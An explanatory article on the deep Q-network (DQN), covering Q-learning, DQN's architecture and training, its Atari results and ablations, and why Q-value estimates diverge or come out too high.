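# Deep Q-learning from pixels: the DQN agent and its use as a baseline for world-model and active inference agents

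## Reinforcement learning from images: the ideas needed

The deep Q-network (DQN) is a program that learns to play video games from screen images and the score. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind (2013) introduced it in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. DQN uses reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, without a teacher who supplies the right answers. It starts without the rules of the game and never builds a model of how the game works.

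Researchers have since used DQN and its successors as standard baselines for agents built on other principles, especially agents that learn to predict their environment and agents that choose actions by probabilistic inference. The significance of such an agent matching or beating DQN depends on how much experience each agent had, what input it received and how much its designers built in. Readers need to know what DQN computes to judge these comparisons, and most of the ideas involved are about twenty years older than DQN.

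### Q-values and how an agent learns them

An agent deals with its environment in steps. At each step the environment is in some state *s*, the agent takes an action *a*, and it receives a reward *r*, which is a single number, while the environment moves on to a next state *s′*. In an Atari game the action is a joystick move and the reward is the change in the score. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The agent looks for a policy with a high return, meaning the sum of all rewards from now on, each shrunk according to how late it comes:

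$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy (2025), *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey, γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 today if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. This gives the agent a slight incentive to collect rewards sooner. With γ at 0, it would consider only the next reward.

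The Q-value of an action in a state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows a stated policy afterwards. For the best possible policy the usual symbol is $Q^*$. An agent that has $Q^*$ can act optimally without looking ahead at all, since it only has to take the action with the highest value in whatever state it finds itself. A rule called the Bellman optimality equation links the optimal value of an action to the optimal values in the state that follows:

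$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[r] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max_{b} Q^*(s',b)\bigr]$$

The value of an action is the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the best action *b* in the next state. Each $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the states the action might lead to.

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins devised in his 1989 thesis, turns this equation into a way of learning. The agent keeps a table with one estimate for each pair of state and action. After every step it adjusts a single entry:

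$$y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b), \qquad Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\, y$$

Here *y* is the target, an estimate of the entry's value based on this one step, and *b* ranges over the actions available in the next state. The step size η, between 0 and 1, sets how far the update moves the old estimate towards the target.

Murphy works through an example in which an agent moves up or down a corridor of five cells. An episode, or one run of the task, ends when the agent enters the cell at either end. Entering the bottom cell gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. The three middle cells are numbered 1 to 3 from the top. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the step size is 1, so each update replaces the old estimate with the target.

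In the first episode the agent wanders, and every update yields 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, until it happens to step down from cell 3 into the goal. Nothing follows the end of an episode, so the target there is the reward alone, and Q(3, down) becomes 1. In the second episode the agent walks straight down. Its move from cell 1 to cell 2 still yields 0, because both estimates for cell 2 are 0 at that moment. Its move from cell 2 to cell 3 yields 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Only in the third episode does the good news reach the top of the corridor, when the move from cell 1 to cell 2 yields 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. After a fourth episode with some detours the table stops changing:

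| Cell | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 1 |

Every entry now satisfies the Bellman equation, and "down" has the higher value in every cell. Moving up from cell 2 reduces the return only slightly, since the agent can turn round, whereas moving up from cell 1 ends the episode with no reward. A step size of 1 works here because the same move always has the same result. In a random environment, the agent would need smaller steps to average over many tries. With a step size of 0.5, for example, Q(3, down) would rise to 0.5 on the first success and 0.75 on the second.

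The reward's effect on the estimates spreads slowly up the corridor because of bootstrapping, which means updating one estimate towards a target that contains another estimate. The agent could instead wait until the episode ends and use the actual return, which would have given cell 1 its correct value of 0.81 in the second episode. But whole-episode returns add up many random events, so they vary a lot between episodes, and the agent learns nothing until the episode is over. Bootstrapping lets the agent learn from each step, though an error in one estimate can spread to others, which becomes a serious problem when a neural network replaces the table.

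The agent also has to explore. If it always took the action with the highest estimate and broke ties by moving up, it would leave the corridor at the top every time, collect nothing, and never learn to act differently. The usual remedy is epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. This method is crude because the random actions are chosen without regard to what the agent has yet to learn.

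Q-learning is an off-policy method, meaning that it learns about one way of acting (always taking the best-rated action) from data produced by another, such as acting with some exploration. In the fourth episode in Murphy's corridor, the agent moves down from cell 1 to cell 2 and then, as an exploratory move, back up. When Q-learning updates the value of the first move, it uses the best value in cell 2, which is 0.9, regardless of the move that followed, so Q(1, down) stays at 0.81. An on-policy method, such as the related method SARSA, uses the value of the action the agent took next. The entry for moving up from cell 2 was still 0 at that point, so with the same step size SARSA would have reset Q(1, down) to 0. DQN relies on off-policy learning because it allows the agent to learn from old data, recorded when it behaved quite differently.

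Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the method finds the optimal values with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. Their proof assumes that the values are stored in a look-up table, and they warn that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly with other representations.

### Why images change the problem

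A table with an entry for every possible input is infeasible for images. DQN's input is four grey images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. If each pixel can take 256 levels of grey, the number of possible inputs has about 68,000 digits. Nearly all of them are noise that no game would ever display, but a table would still fail on the rest, because a player hardly ever sees exactly the same run of images twice, and what is learned for one screen doesn't apply to another that differs by a single pixel.

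A function approximator avoids this. It is a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, that estimates a state's Q-values. DQN uses a convolutional neural network, a type of network suited to images. To learn from a step, the program computes the same target as before, then shifts all the weights slightly to reduce the squared gap between target and estimate. Similar screens then receive similar values, including screens the agent has never seen. But Riedmiller (2005), in *Neural Fitted Q Iteration*, points out that because the weights are shared, a change made for one part of the state space can alter the values anywhere else and undo what the network had learned there. In Riedmiller's experience, this was the main reason such learning was slow and unreliable.

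A second difficulty with images is that the Q-learning update assumes the agent knows which state it is in, and a single image often doesn't show this. This problem is called partial observability. A still frame from Pong shows where the ball is but not whether it is moving left or right. For a pole balanced on a cart, Riedmiller's program received the pole's angle and the speed at which the angle was changing, but a photograph would have supplied only the angle. In theory, Mnih and colleagues handle the problem by defining the state as the entire sequence of screens and actions so far. In practice, they give the network the last four frames as one stack, so that it can detect motion from the differences between them.

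Stacking four frames lets DQN infer velocities, but gives it no information about anything that happened before those frames. *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (Lin, 1992) gives the example of a robot that must open a box, put an object inside and close it. When the box is closed, the robot cannot see whether the object is already inside, so it must remember or find out another way, such as by weighing the box. An agent with a memory longer than four frames may therefore beat DQN at such a task because of its memory alone.

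### Three families of agents

DQN is a model-free agent, meaning that it learns directly from experience without predicting what the environment will do next. Model-free agents can learn values or a policy. Choosing an action takes little computation, since DQN needs only one pass through its network. However, learning often takes a very large number of steps, because all of the agent's information has to come from real interaction with the environment. An agent's sample efficiency is how well it performs for a given amount of interaction. Researchers developing other agents most often try to improve on DQN by this measure.

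World-model agents learn to predict what they will observe after each action, and usually what reward they will get. If the observations are images, many of these agents first compress each image into a short code and make their predictions in terms of that code. An agent can use the predictions in two main ways. It can try out several courses of action in the model before it moves, as a chess program does, or it can update its values or its policy on imagined experience. The idea goes back at least to Dyna, a design Richard Sutton presented in 1990, in which the agent learns the model while it acts. Imagined steps require no interaction with the real environment, so a good model should make an agent more sample-efficient, but an agent that trains on a poor model learns things that are false.

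Active inference comes from neuroscience. An active inference agent also has a model of its environment, a probabilistic one, and it perceives and acts to minimise free energy, which measures how badly the model fits what the agent observes and what it prefers to observe. The agent perceives by revising its beliefs about the hidden state of the environment, and it acts by favouring plans with low expected free energy. In the standard form, expected free energy is lower for plans that lead to preferred observations and for plans that promise information, so the agent can explore without the random moves of epsilon-greedy. Preferences replace the reward used in the other two families. To compare an active inference agent with DQN, researchers have to express the game score as preferred observations, and how they do this can help or hinder the agent.

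### Work before 2013

The best-known early success was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program by Gerald Tesauro. Backgammon has more than 10²⁰ positions, too many to store in a table, so TD-Gammon used a small neural network that learned by bootstrapping from games against itself. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that, given only the raw board as input, a network with 40 hidden units matched Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games, after 200,000 games. Adding hand-made features improved it much further. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point.

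TD-Gammon estimated the value of positions, whereas DQN estimates the value of actions. Position values were enough for TD-Gammon because the program contained the rules and could compute where each legal move would lead. An agent that sees only a screen can't compute this. According to Mnih and colleagues, attempts to repeat TD-Gammon's success in chess, Go and checkers went less well, and many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice force a program to explore.

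Experience replay, one of the main parts of DQN, comes from Lin's 1992 paper. The agent stores its past steps and trains on them repeatedly. The paper also contains what looks like a forerunner of the comparisons between DQN and world-model agents. Lin had several agents learn to survive in a world of 25 by 25 cells with food, obstacles and four enemies. Some replayed stored experience, while others learned a model of the world and practised with it. Replay was consistently better when the agents had to learn the model themselves, but neither approach had a clear advantage when Lin gave them a perfect model. Lin tested only a rather modest use of a model, however, as the planner looked one step ahead and started only from states the agent had visited.

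Lin explained the result by saying that "the collection of past experiences is a model", and one that takes no time to learn, which blurs the line between model-free and model-based methods. Watkins and Dayan had made a related observation, that replaying remembered steps endlessly leads to the optimal values for the sample of the world that the agent has recorded. DQN counts as model-free because it doesn't predict what the environment will do, but it has a large store of past steps. Comparing it with a world-model agent is therefore partly a comparison of two ways of reusing the same data.

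Riedmiller took replay to its limit in 2005 with neural fitted Q-iteration, which stores every step the agent has taken, computes targets for all of them, trains the network on the whole set, and then repeats the process with new targets. On the pole-balancing task, training on 200 short episodes of random actions, about two minutes of real time, succeeded in all 50 repetitions of the experiment. With 50 episodes, it succeeded in 23 of the 50. That is very little data, but the input was only two numbers and the network had only two layers of five units. The computation in each round also grows with the number of stored steps, which makes the method impractical for millions of game frames.

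Lange and Riedmiller (2010), in *Deep Learning of Visual Control Policies*, extended this approach to synthetic and real images. They first trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them, and then ran fitted Q-iteration on those numbers. Murphy credits them with the first deep reinforcement learning from pixels, before DQN. Even so, Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, recalls that until 2013 neural networks had a reputation among games researchers for being too slow and inaccurate to be useful.

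The two-stage design can discard small details that the agent needs. An autoencoder keeps whatever helps it reconstruct the image, and a ball a few pixels wide may contribute very little to that, even if the whole game depends on it. This weakness also matters for some of DQN's later rivals, which compress the image first and learn to act afterwards. Mnih and colleagues trained a single network from pixels to Q-values, so that it could learn the features that matter for choosing an action.

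## The deep Q-network on Atari games

The first version of DQN, from 2013, played seven Atari games. In 2015, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues presented a larger version with a more stable learning rule in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* and tested it on 49 games. Researchers today usually use "DQN" to mean the 2015 agent.

### From the screen to an action

DQN plays on an emulator, a program that imitates the Atari 2600 games console. The emulator produces 60 frames a second, each 210 by 160 pixels, in a palette of 128 colours. Before the agent chooses a move, its program reduces the latest frames to an input that a network can process with little computation.

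The program begins by merging the current frame with the one before it, keeping the higher value at each pixel. The console could show only a few moving objects at once, so some games drew certain objects in even frames and others in odd ones. Parr (2025), in *DQN and Atari Games*, a set of lecture slides from Duke University, gives the ghosts in Pac-Man as an example. A ghost may be missing from a single frame, and merging two frames restores it. The program then keeps only the luminance, or brightness, of each pixel and shrinks the picture to 84 by 84 pixels. Without colour, two objects that differ only in hue can look alike.

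Finally, the program stacks the four latest pictures. The agent receives only every fourth frame, so it makes 15 decisions per second of play, and the emulator repeats each chosen action on the three frames in between. The stack therefore reaches back 12 frames, or a fifth of a second. Mnih and colleagues report that stacks of three or five pictures also work. Skipping frames saves a lot of computation because running the emulator for one frame takes much less than running the network.

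The stack then passes through the convolutional network. The first layer has 32 filters. A filter is a grid of weights, here 8 by 8 for each of the four pictures, or 256 weights in all. The program lays the filter over one patch of the stack, multiplies each pixel by the matching weight, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative result with 0. It then shifts the filter by four pixels (the stride) and repeats. A filter of width *k* that moves in strides of *s* across an image of width *n* fits in (*n* − *k*)/*s* + 1 positions, which here is (84 − 8)/4 + 1 = 20. Each filter therefore produces a 20 by 20 map of where its pattern occurs, and the second layer takes the 32 maps as its input. The same arithmetic gives the sizes of the other layers:

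| Layer | Make-up | Output | Weights, with constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 32 filters of 8 × 8, stride 4 | 20 × 20 × 32 | 8,224 |
| Second convolution | 64 filters of 4 × 4, stride 2 | 9 × 9 × 64 | 32,832 |
| Third convolution | 64 filters of 3 × 3, stride 1 | 7 × 7 × 64 | 36,928 |
| First fully connected layer | 512 units | 512 | 1,606,144 |
| Output | one unit per action | up to 18 | 9,234 |

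For a game with 18 actions the total is about 1.69 million, and some 95% of that sits in the first fully connected layer. (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, used the same architecture and put the figure at approximately 1.5 million.)

The convolutional layers need so few weights because each filter uses the same ones at every position. A first layer that connected every input number to each of its 12,800 outputs would need 361 million weights. Sharing weights also means that a filter that responds to a ball in one corner responds to it anywhere on the screen. But each number in the third layer depends on a patch of only 36 by 36 pixels, so these layers can't relate a ball near the top of the screen to a paddle at the bottom. The 512 units can, since each receives all 3,136 numbers from the third layer.

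The output layer gives one Q-value for each action that is valid in the game, between 4 and 18 of them, and the agent normally takes the action with the highest value. Some earlier programs, including Riedmiller's, fed the network a state and one action and got a single value, so comparing 18 actions required running the network 18 times. One pass through DQN's network takes about 9.4 million multiplications, so 18 passes would take 168 million, whereas giving the network 18 outputs instead of one adds fewer than 9,000. This also saves computation in training, because each target requires the highest value among all the actions in the next state. The design requires a finite list of actions, such as the 18 settings of a joystick with a button, so controlling a steering wheel would require dividing its range into discrete positions.

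Mnih and colleagues recorded the network's Q-values during a rally in Pong, in which the agent controlled the right-hand paddle. While the ball was still some way off, every action had a value of about 0.7, because the choice of action made almost no difference yet. As the ball came closer and the paddle had to move up to meet it, the value of "up" stayed high and the value of "down" fell to −0.9, since moving down would have lost the point.

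### The training algorithm

Training requires two copies of the network. The online network, with weights θ, chooses the actions and does the learning. The target network has older weights, θ⁻, and serves only to compute targets. At the start θ is random, θ⁻ is a copy of θ, and the replay memory is empty. The program then repeats these steps:

1. The agent picks an action by the epsilon-greedy rule, using the online network's values.
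2. The emulator carries out the action and returns a new image and the change in the score. The program replaces any gain with 1 and any loss with −1, and leaves 0 as it is.
3. The program stores the transition, which consists of the old stack, the action, the reward and the new stack. The memory holds the latest million transitions, and once it is full, each new one overwrites the oldest.
4. The program draws a minibatch of 32 transitions at random from the memory, all with equal probability.
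5. For each of the 32, it computes a target: the reward plus γ times the target network's highest value for the new stack, or the reward alone if the episode ended there. The discount factor γ is 0.99.
6. It shifts the weights θ slightly, so as to reduce the squared gap between the targets and the online network's estimates.
7. After every *C* updates, it copies θ into θ⁻.

Step 6 reduces the following loss, in which the average runs over transitions drawn from the memory:

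$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2\right]$$

DQN uses the Q-learning rule from the corridor example with a network in place of the table, and adds a replay memory and a second set of weights.

The replay memory, which Mnih and colleagues took from Lin, lets the agent reuse its data. Sampling from it at random also breaks up runs of nearly identical frames, which would otherwise push the weights repeatedly in one direction. Mnih and colleagues add that the agent's policy affects the data it learns from. If the agent currently prefers to move left, its newest data come mostly from the left side of the screen, and if an update then tips the preference to the right, the data change abruptly as well. This can create a feedback loop in which the agent gets stuck with a poor policy. Mixing data from many past policies dampens the loop.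 But sampling all transitions equally is wasteful, as Mnih and colleagues acknowledge, because a rare and informative transition is no more likely to be chosen than an uneventful one.

The target network addresses a different feedback loop. Successive frame stacks look almost the same, so raising an action's value in one tends to raise the values in the next. If the same weights supplied the target, the target would rise along with the estimate, and the values could oscillate or diverge. Computing the target with a frozen copy of the weights keeps it fixed until the copy is next updated.

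Clipping the rewards lets the same settings work for games whose scores differ by orders of magnitude. It also limits the Q-values, since with a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that earned a reward of 1 at every step forever would have a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. But the agent can't tell a small reward from a large one. In a game with targets worth 10 and 200 points, DQN learns to collect as many targets as possible, and sooner rather than later, even though it is finally evaluated on points.

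To explore, the agent acts at random with probability ε, which falls linearly from 1 to 0.1 over the first million steps and stays there for the rest of training. Even late in training, the agent therefore makes about 1.5 random choices per second of play. In games with several lives, the program also treats the loss of a life as the end of an episode during training, so the agent learns to expect no further reward after losing one.

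The 2015 paper gives DQN's training time as 50 million frames, "around 38 days of game experience", but at 60 frames a second, 50 million frames last less than ten days. The two figures agree if each of the 50 million is an agent step of four frames, which makes 200 million frames, or 38.6 days. Van Hasselt and colleagues, who reproduced the set-up, give 200 million frames per game, or about a week of training on one graphics processor. The smaller number still circulates, for example in Parr's slides, and taking it literally overstates DQN's sample efficiency by a factor of four. If each transition in the replay memory also spans four frames, the million stored transitions cover about 18.5 hours of play, the most recent 2% of a full training run.

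### One update in numbers

Suppose that in Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, the agent moved left and the ball knocked out a brick. The program later draws this transition from the memory. The reward is 1 after clipping. The target network's highest value for the new stack is 10, and the online network currently gives "left" in the old stack a value of 9.5. The target and the error are then:

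$$y = 1 + 0.99 \times 10 = 10.9, \qquad y - Q(s,a;\theta) = 10.9 - 9.5 = 1.4$$

The program now clips the error as well, to the range from −1 to 1, so it treats 1.4 as 1. Under a plain squared loss, the weight update would grow in proportion to the error. With clipping, an error of 14 has no more effect than an error of 1, which keeps a single unusual transition from changing the weights too much. The resulting loss is quadratic for errors between −1 and 1 and linear outside that range. If the agent had lost its life on this step instead, the target would have been 0, the error −9.5 and the clipped error −1.

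The program then slightly adjusts all the weights in the direction that raises the value of "left", and the new estimate might be 9.501. How far the weights move depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, and on its learning rate. CleanRL's *Deep Q-Learning (DQN)*, which documents a reimplementation, reports that the 2015 agent used the RMSProp optimiser with a learning rate of 0.00025. CleanRL's own version uses Adam, a more popular optimiser, with a learning rate of 0.0001, so two agents called DQN can differ in details that affect the score.

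The same example shows why DQN uses a target network. Suppose several updates have raised the value of "left" by 0.5, to 10, and have also raised the values for the very similar next stack by 0.5. If the online network supplied the target, the target would now be 1 + 0.99 × 10.5 = 11.395, and the error would be 1.395, almost as large as before the updates. With the frozen copy, the target is still 10.9, and the error has shrunk to 0.9. Real updates don't carry over this completely from one stack to the next, but to the extent that they do, a target computed by the online network moves with the estimate.

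### The 2013 agent and its scores

The 2013 agent was smaller than the 2015 agent. It had two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, followed by a layer of 256 units, for a total of about 680,000 weights. It trained for 10 million frames by the paper's count. It did not merge neighbouring frames, so the blinking lasers in Space Invaders were invisible when it used every fourth frame. Mnih and colleagues had it use every third frame in that game only. The 2015 agent merges neighbouring frames and uses every fourth one in all its games.

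The larger difference is that the 2013 agent had no separate target network. In the algorithm as printed, the current weights produce both the estimate and the target, so the target moves with every update. The paper's equations are misleading on this point because their formula for the target uses fixed weights "from the previous iteration". Later accounts often credit the 2013 paper with the target network. The course slides *3.1 DQN*, for instance, cite it for both replay and target networks. Without a target network, Mnih and colleagues still saw no divergence in any of their 2013 experiments, although the scores during training were very noisy.

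They compared the agent with two earlier programs that had learned with Sarsa, the on-policy relative of Q-learning, and with an expert human player who had practised each game for about two hours. The scores are averages for the programs and medians for the human:

| Game | Random play | Sarsa | Contingency | DQN (2013) | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 996 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
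| Breakout | 1.2 | 5.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 129 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −19 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 614 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 665 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 268 | 581 | 3,690 |

Both earlier programs computed values as a weighted sum of hand-made visual features. The one in the "Contingency" column also learned which parts of the screen the player controls. Both programs subtracted the background and gave each colour its own channel, which in many Atari games nearly amounts to labelling the objects. DQN received only grey pixels and still beat both programs on all seven games. The paper's abstract reports six of seven because it also counts an evolutionary method, which used a hand-made object detector and scored 1,720 in its best game of Space Invaders, compared with 1,075 in DQN's best.

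DQN beat the human player at Breakout, Enduro and Pong. Mnih and colleagues call its performance on Beam Rider close to human, which is generous, as it covered about half the distance from the random-play score to the human score. On Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders, it covered between 6% and 11% of that distance. Mnih and colleagues attribute these failures to the games' need for strategies that extend over long stretches of time.

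### The 2015 results

Mnih and colleagues (2015) trained a separate network from scratch on each of 49 games, using the same architecture and settings throughout. They showed that one method worked across many games, although each network could play only one. They chose the settings through an informal search on five of the games (Pong, Breakout, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Beam Rider), so the other 44 are a cleaner test of how well the method generalizes.

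Each trained agent played its game 30 times, for up to five minutes each, from varied starting positions and with a 5% chance of choosing a random action at each decision (ε = 0.05). The varied starts and random actions keep an agent from succeeding by replaying one memorised sequence. A professional games tester played about 20 rounds of each game under the same time limit, with the sound off, after about two hours of practice.

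To compare games with very different scores, the 2015 paper uses what researchers now call the human-normalised score:

$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}$$

Random play gets 0% and the human tester 100%. DQN scored higher than the best earlier learning programs on 43 of the 49 games. On 29 it exceeded 75% of the human score by this measure, which was the level Mnih and colleagues had set for calling it comparable to a human. *Nature DQN*, an online commentary, reproduces the scores for a number of games, among them these:

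| Game | Random play | Human | DQN (2015) | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,298 | 42,684 | 2,539% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 1,327% |
| Space Invaders | 148 | 1,652 | 1,976 | 122% |
| Q*bert | 163.9 | 13,455 | 10,596 | 78% |
| Seaquest | 68.4 | 20,182 | 5,286 | 26% |
| Private Eye | 24.9 | 69,571 | 1,788 | 2.5% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,367 | 0 | 0% |

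For Breakout the calculation is (401.2 − 1.7)/(31.8 − 1.7) = 13.27. The agent had found the best strategy for this game, which is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall and send the ball up behind it, where it knocks out many bricks by itself. The agent's predicted values rose as it carried out this strategy, from about 17 while it was clearing the lowest bricks to about 21 when the ball was about to break through and above 23 once it had.

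Normalised scores can be misleading. In Video Pinball the tester scored only 6% more than random play, so the agent's 2,539% mostly reflects division by a small number. The human scores also depend on the tester and the rules. The 2013 paper reports a human score of 3,690 for Space Invaders, more than twice the 1,652 reported in 2015. Measured against the 2013 score, the 2015 agent would have reached about 52% instead of 122%, missing the 75% mark. The human scores for Beam Rider, Q*bert and Seaquest were also higher in 2013. The five-minute limit may explain part of the gap, but "human level on Atari" can refer to very different standards.

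DQN's clearest failure was Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored zero and one of the earlier learning programs scored 259. The player moves through many rooms of keys and doors, and has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring. An agent that explores by random joystick moves almost never completes the series. Every target is then 0 plus a discounted 0, as in the first episode in Murphy's corridor, so the network has nothing to learn from.

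Discounting makes distant goals even harder to learn. With γ at 0.99 and 15 steps per second, a reward's weight halves with every 4.6 seconds of delay, so a reward 20 seconds away counts for about 5% of its full value. DQN is well suited to games such as Breakout and Boxing, where rewards are frequent and depend on the last few seconds of play. An agent that beats DQN on a game like Montezuma's Revenge has overcome a known weakness in DQN's exploration, but it may not play other games better.

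Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015), in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, also criticize the comparison with earlier programs. They object that Mnih and colleagues trained only one agent per game, which made it impossible to tell a good method from a lucky run, and that later re-evaluations had already produced different scores. They add that DQN used information about each game that other programs did not have. The 2015 DQN paper lists the number of valid actions and the count of remaining lives among the agent's inputs, whereas the convention was to offer all 18 actions in every game. The earlier programs had also trained on much less data. The linear ones had played 5,000 episodes of at most five minutes each, or at most 90 million frames and usually far fewer, while DQN trained on 200 million. Even under equal conditions, the earlier programs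 would probably not have caught up on Breakout, where the best of them scored about 6. On games where the margin was small, though, longer training could account for some of DQN's 43 wins.

### Which parts made the difference

Mnih and colleagues also ran an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to find out what each contributes. They trained agents on five games with every combination of replay on or off and target network on or off. In a further test they kept both but replaced the convolutional network with a single linear layer, which can only compute a weighted sum of the pixels. The figures below come from two sets of lecture slides, Brunskill (2022), in *Lecture 6*, from a Stanford course, for the linear network, and Parr's for the rest:

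| Game | Convolutional, neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both | Linear, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 | 3 |
| Enduro | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 | 62 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 | 2,345 |
| Seaquest | 276 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 | 656 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 | 301 |

Without either replay or the target network, a deep network trained by Q-learning can barely play Breakout. Replay alone raises the score more than the target network alone in every game except Seaquest. Adding the target network to replay then raises the score by between 21% (Enduro) and 82% (River Raid) in four of the games, and multiplies it by 3.5 in Seaquest. The target network therefore matters a good deal, but its effect varies widely between games, and an experiment on Breakout alone would make it look like a minor improvement.

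According to the 2015 paper, the linear network had both replay and a target network, so the fair comparison is with the full DQN, which outscores it in all five games, by a factor of about three in River Raid and about a hundred in Breakout. The linear network also scores lower in every game than the convolutional network with replay alone, so the choice of network mattered at least as much as the target network did. Brunskill notes that using a deep network sometimes hurt performance, but she is comparing the linear network with a convolutional one that had neither replay nor a target network.

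These agents trained for only 10 million frames by the paper's count, a fifth of the full run. Mnih and colleagues tried three learning rates for each variant, tested each agent every 250,000 frames, and reported the highest average score. Each figure is therefore the best of some 120 measurements, which favours variants with erratic scores. But they had tuned the remaining settings for the complete agent, which puts the reduced ones at a disadvantage. The 2013 agent also had replay and no target network, yet it averaged 1,705 in Seaquest with a smaller network, about twice the 823 in the table. The evaluations differed, but such a large gap suggests that each part's contribution depends heavily on the rest of the set-up.

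The linear network received raw pixels, so its poor scores don't show whether a program has to learn its own features. Liang and colleagues suspected that much of DQN's success came from the structure its designers gave the network. Convolution treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears, small filters suit the small objects in Atari graphics, and stacked frames reveal motion. Liang and colleagues added these properties one by one to a linear learner with fixed features.

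Liang and colleagues began with 28,672 simple features, each recording whether a certain colour is present in a certain tile of the screen. They then added features for pairs of colours at a given distance anywhere on the screen, such as a yellow pixel three tiles below a red one. This addition alone raised the average score in Pong from −19.2, the best of the older linear results, to 4.9, and the new features outperformed all four older sets on 41 of 53 games. The Breakout score remained far below DQN's, at 13.5. After they also added motion features and improved object detection, the linear learner's overall performance was competitive with DQN's.

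The final set contains many millions of features, designed by people who knew what Atari games look like. DQN played comparably or better without anyone specifying that pairs of coloured objects matter. Still, a weighted sum over a fixed list of which colours appear near which others is enough to compete with DQN on much of the benchmark. This weakens the idea that a high score requires a rich understanding of each game.

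## Why Q-values diverge or come out too high

Watkins and Dayan's proof that Q-learning finds the optimal values applies only when the values are stored in a table. DQN stores them in a network, where its estimates can diverge, meaning that they grow without limit, if an update for one state also raises the target for that update. The estimates can also come out too high, because every target contains the largest of several inaccurate estimates, which is usually too large. Small changes to DQN reduce both errors, so an agent may outperform the 2015 version only because that version lacks these known fixes.

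### The deadly triad

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning the "deadly triad". Function approximation lets an update for one state change the values of others. Bootstrapping feeds those changed values back into the targets. With off-policy learning, the agent may seldom update the states whose values it bootstraps from, so errors there go uncorrected. DQN has all three, and replaying steps from many past policies makes its learning more off-policy.

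Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, illustrate the danger with an example that John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy published in 1997. State A leads to state B, and all rewards are 0. The function approximator has a single weight *w* and gives A the value *w* and B the value 2*w*. The correct values are both 0, so *w* should be 0. Now suppose the program updates only A, with step size η:

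$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(\gamma \cdot 2w - w) = \bigl(1 + \eta\,(2\gamma - 1)\bigr)\,w$$

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies *w* by 1.098. If *w* starts at 10, the target for A is 0.99 × 20 = 19.8, and the error is 9.8. The update raises *w* to 10.98, which also raises B's value from 20 to 21.96. The target is now 21.74, and the error has grown to 10.76. After 100 updates, *w* is more than 11,000 times its original size. With a lower discount factor *w* grows more slowly, but it still diverges if the factor is above 0.5.

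*TD Convergence*, a 2023 analysis of the same example, argues that the values diverge because B's value depends more strongly on *w* than A's does. If A's value were 2*w* and B's were *w*, an update for A would shrink *w* by about 20%.

Updates for B pull *w* back towards 0, but only weakly. In the version in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), B leads back to itself, so an update there moves the estimate 2*w* towards 0.99 × 2*w* and shrinks *w* by 0.4%. It takes 24 such updates to cancel one update for A. An on-policy learner would make that many, because it passes through A once and then stays in B. If the data contain both states equally often, *w* still grows by about 9.4% with each pair of updates.

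### What a target network can and can't prevent

A target network delays the divergence but doesn't prevent it. It computes A's target from an older weight *w*⁻, so the target stays at 1.98*w*⁻ while *w* moves towards it and stops there. At the next copy, *w*⁻ takes on the larger value and the target nearly doubles. If the program copies the weight every 100 updates, *w* grows by a factor of 1.98 over the first 100 updates, compared with 11,000 without a target network. After 1,000 updates and ten copies, it has grown about 930-fold.

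DQN's error clipping doesn't prevent divergence either. Without a target network, once the error exceeds 1, each update adds a constant 0.1 to *w*, so *w* grows linearly instead of exponentially, but still without limit.

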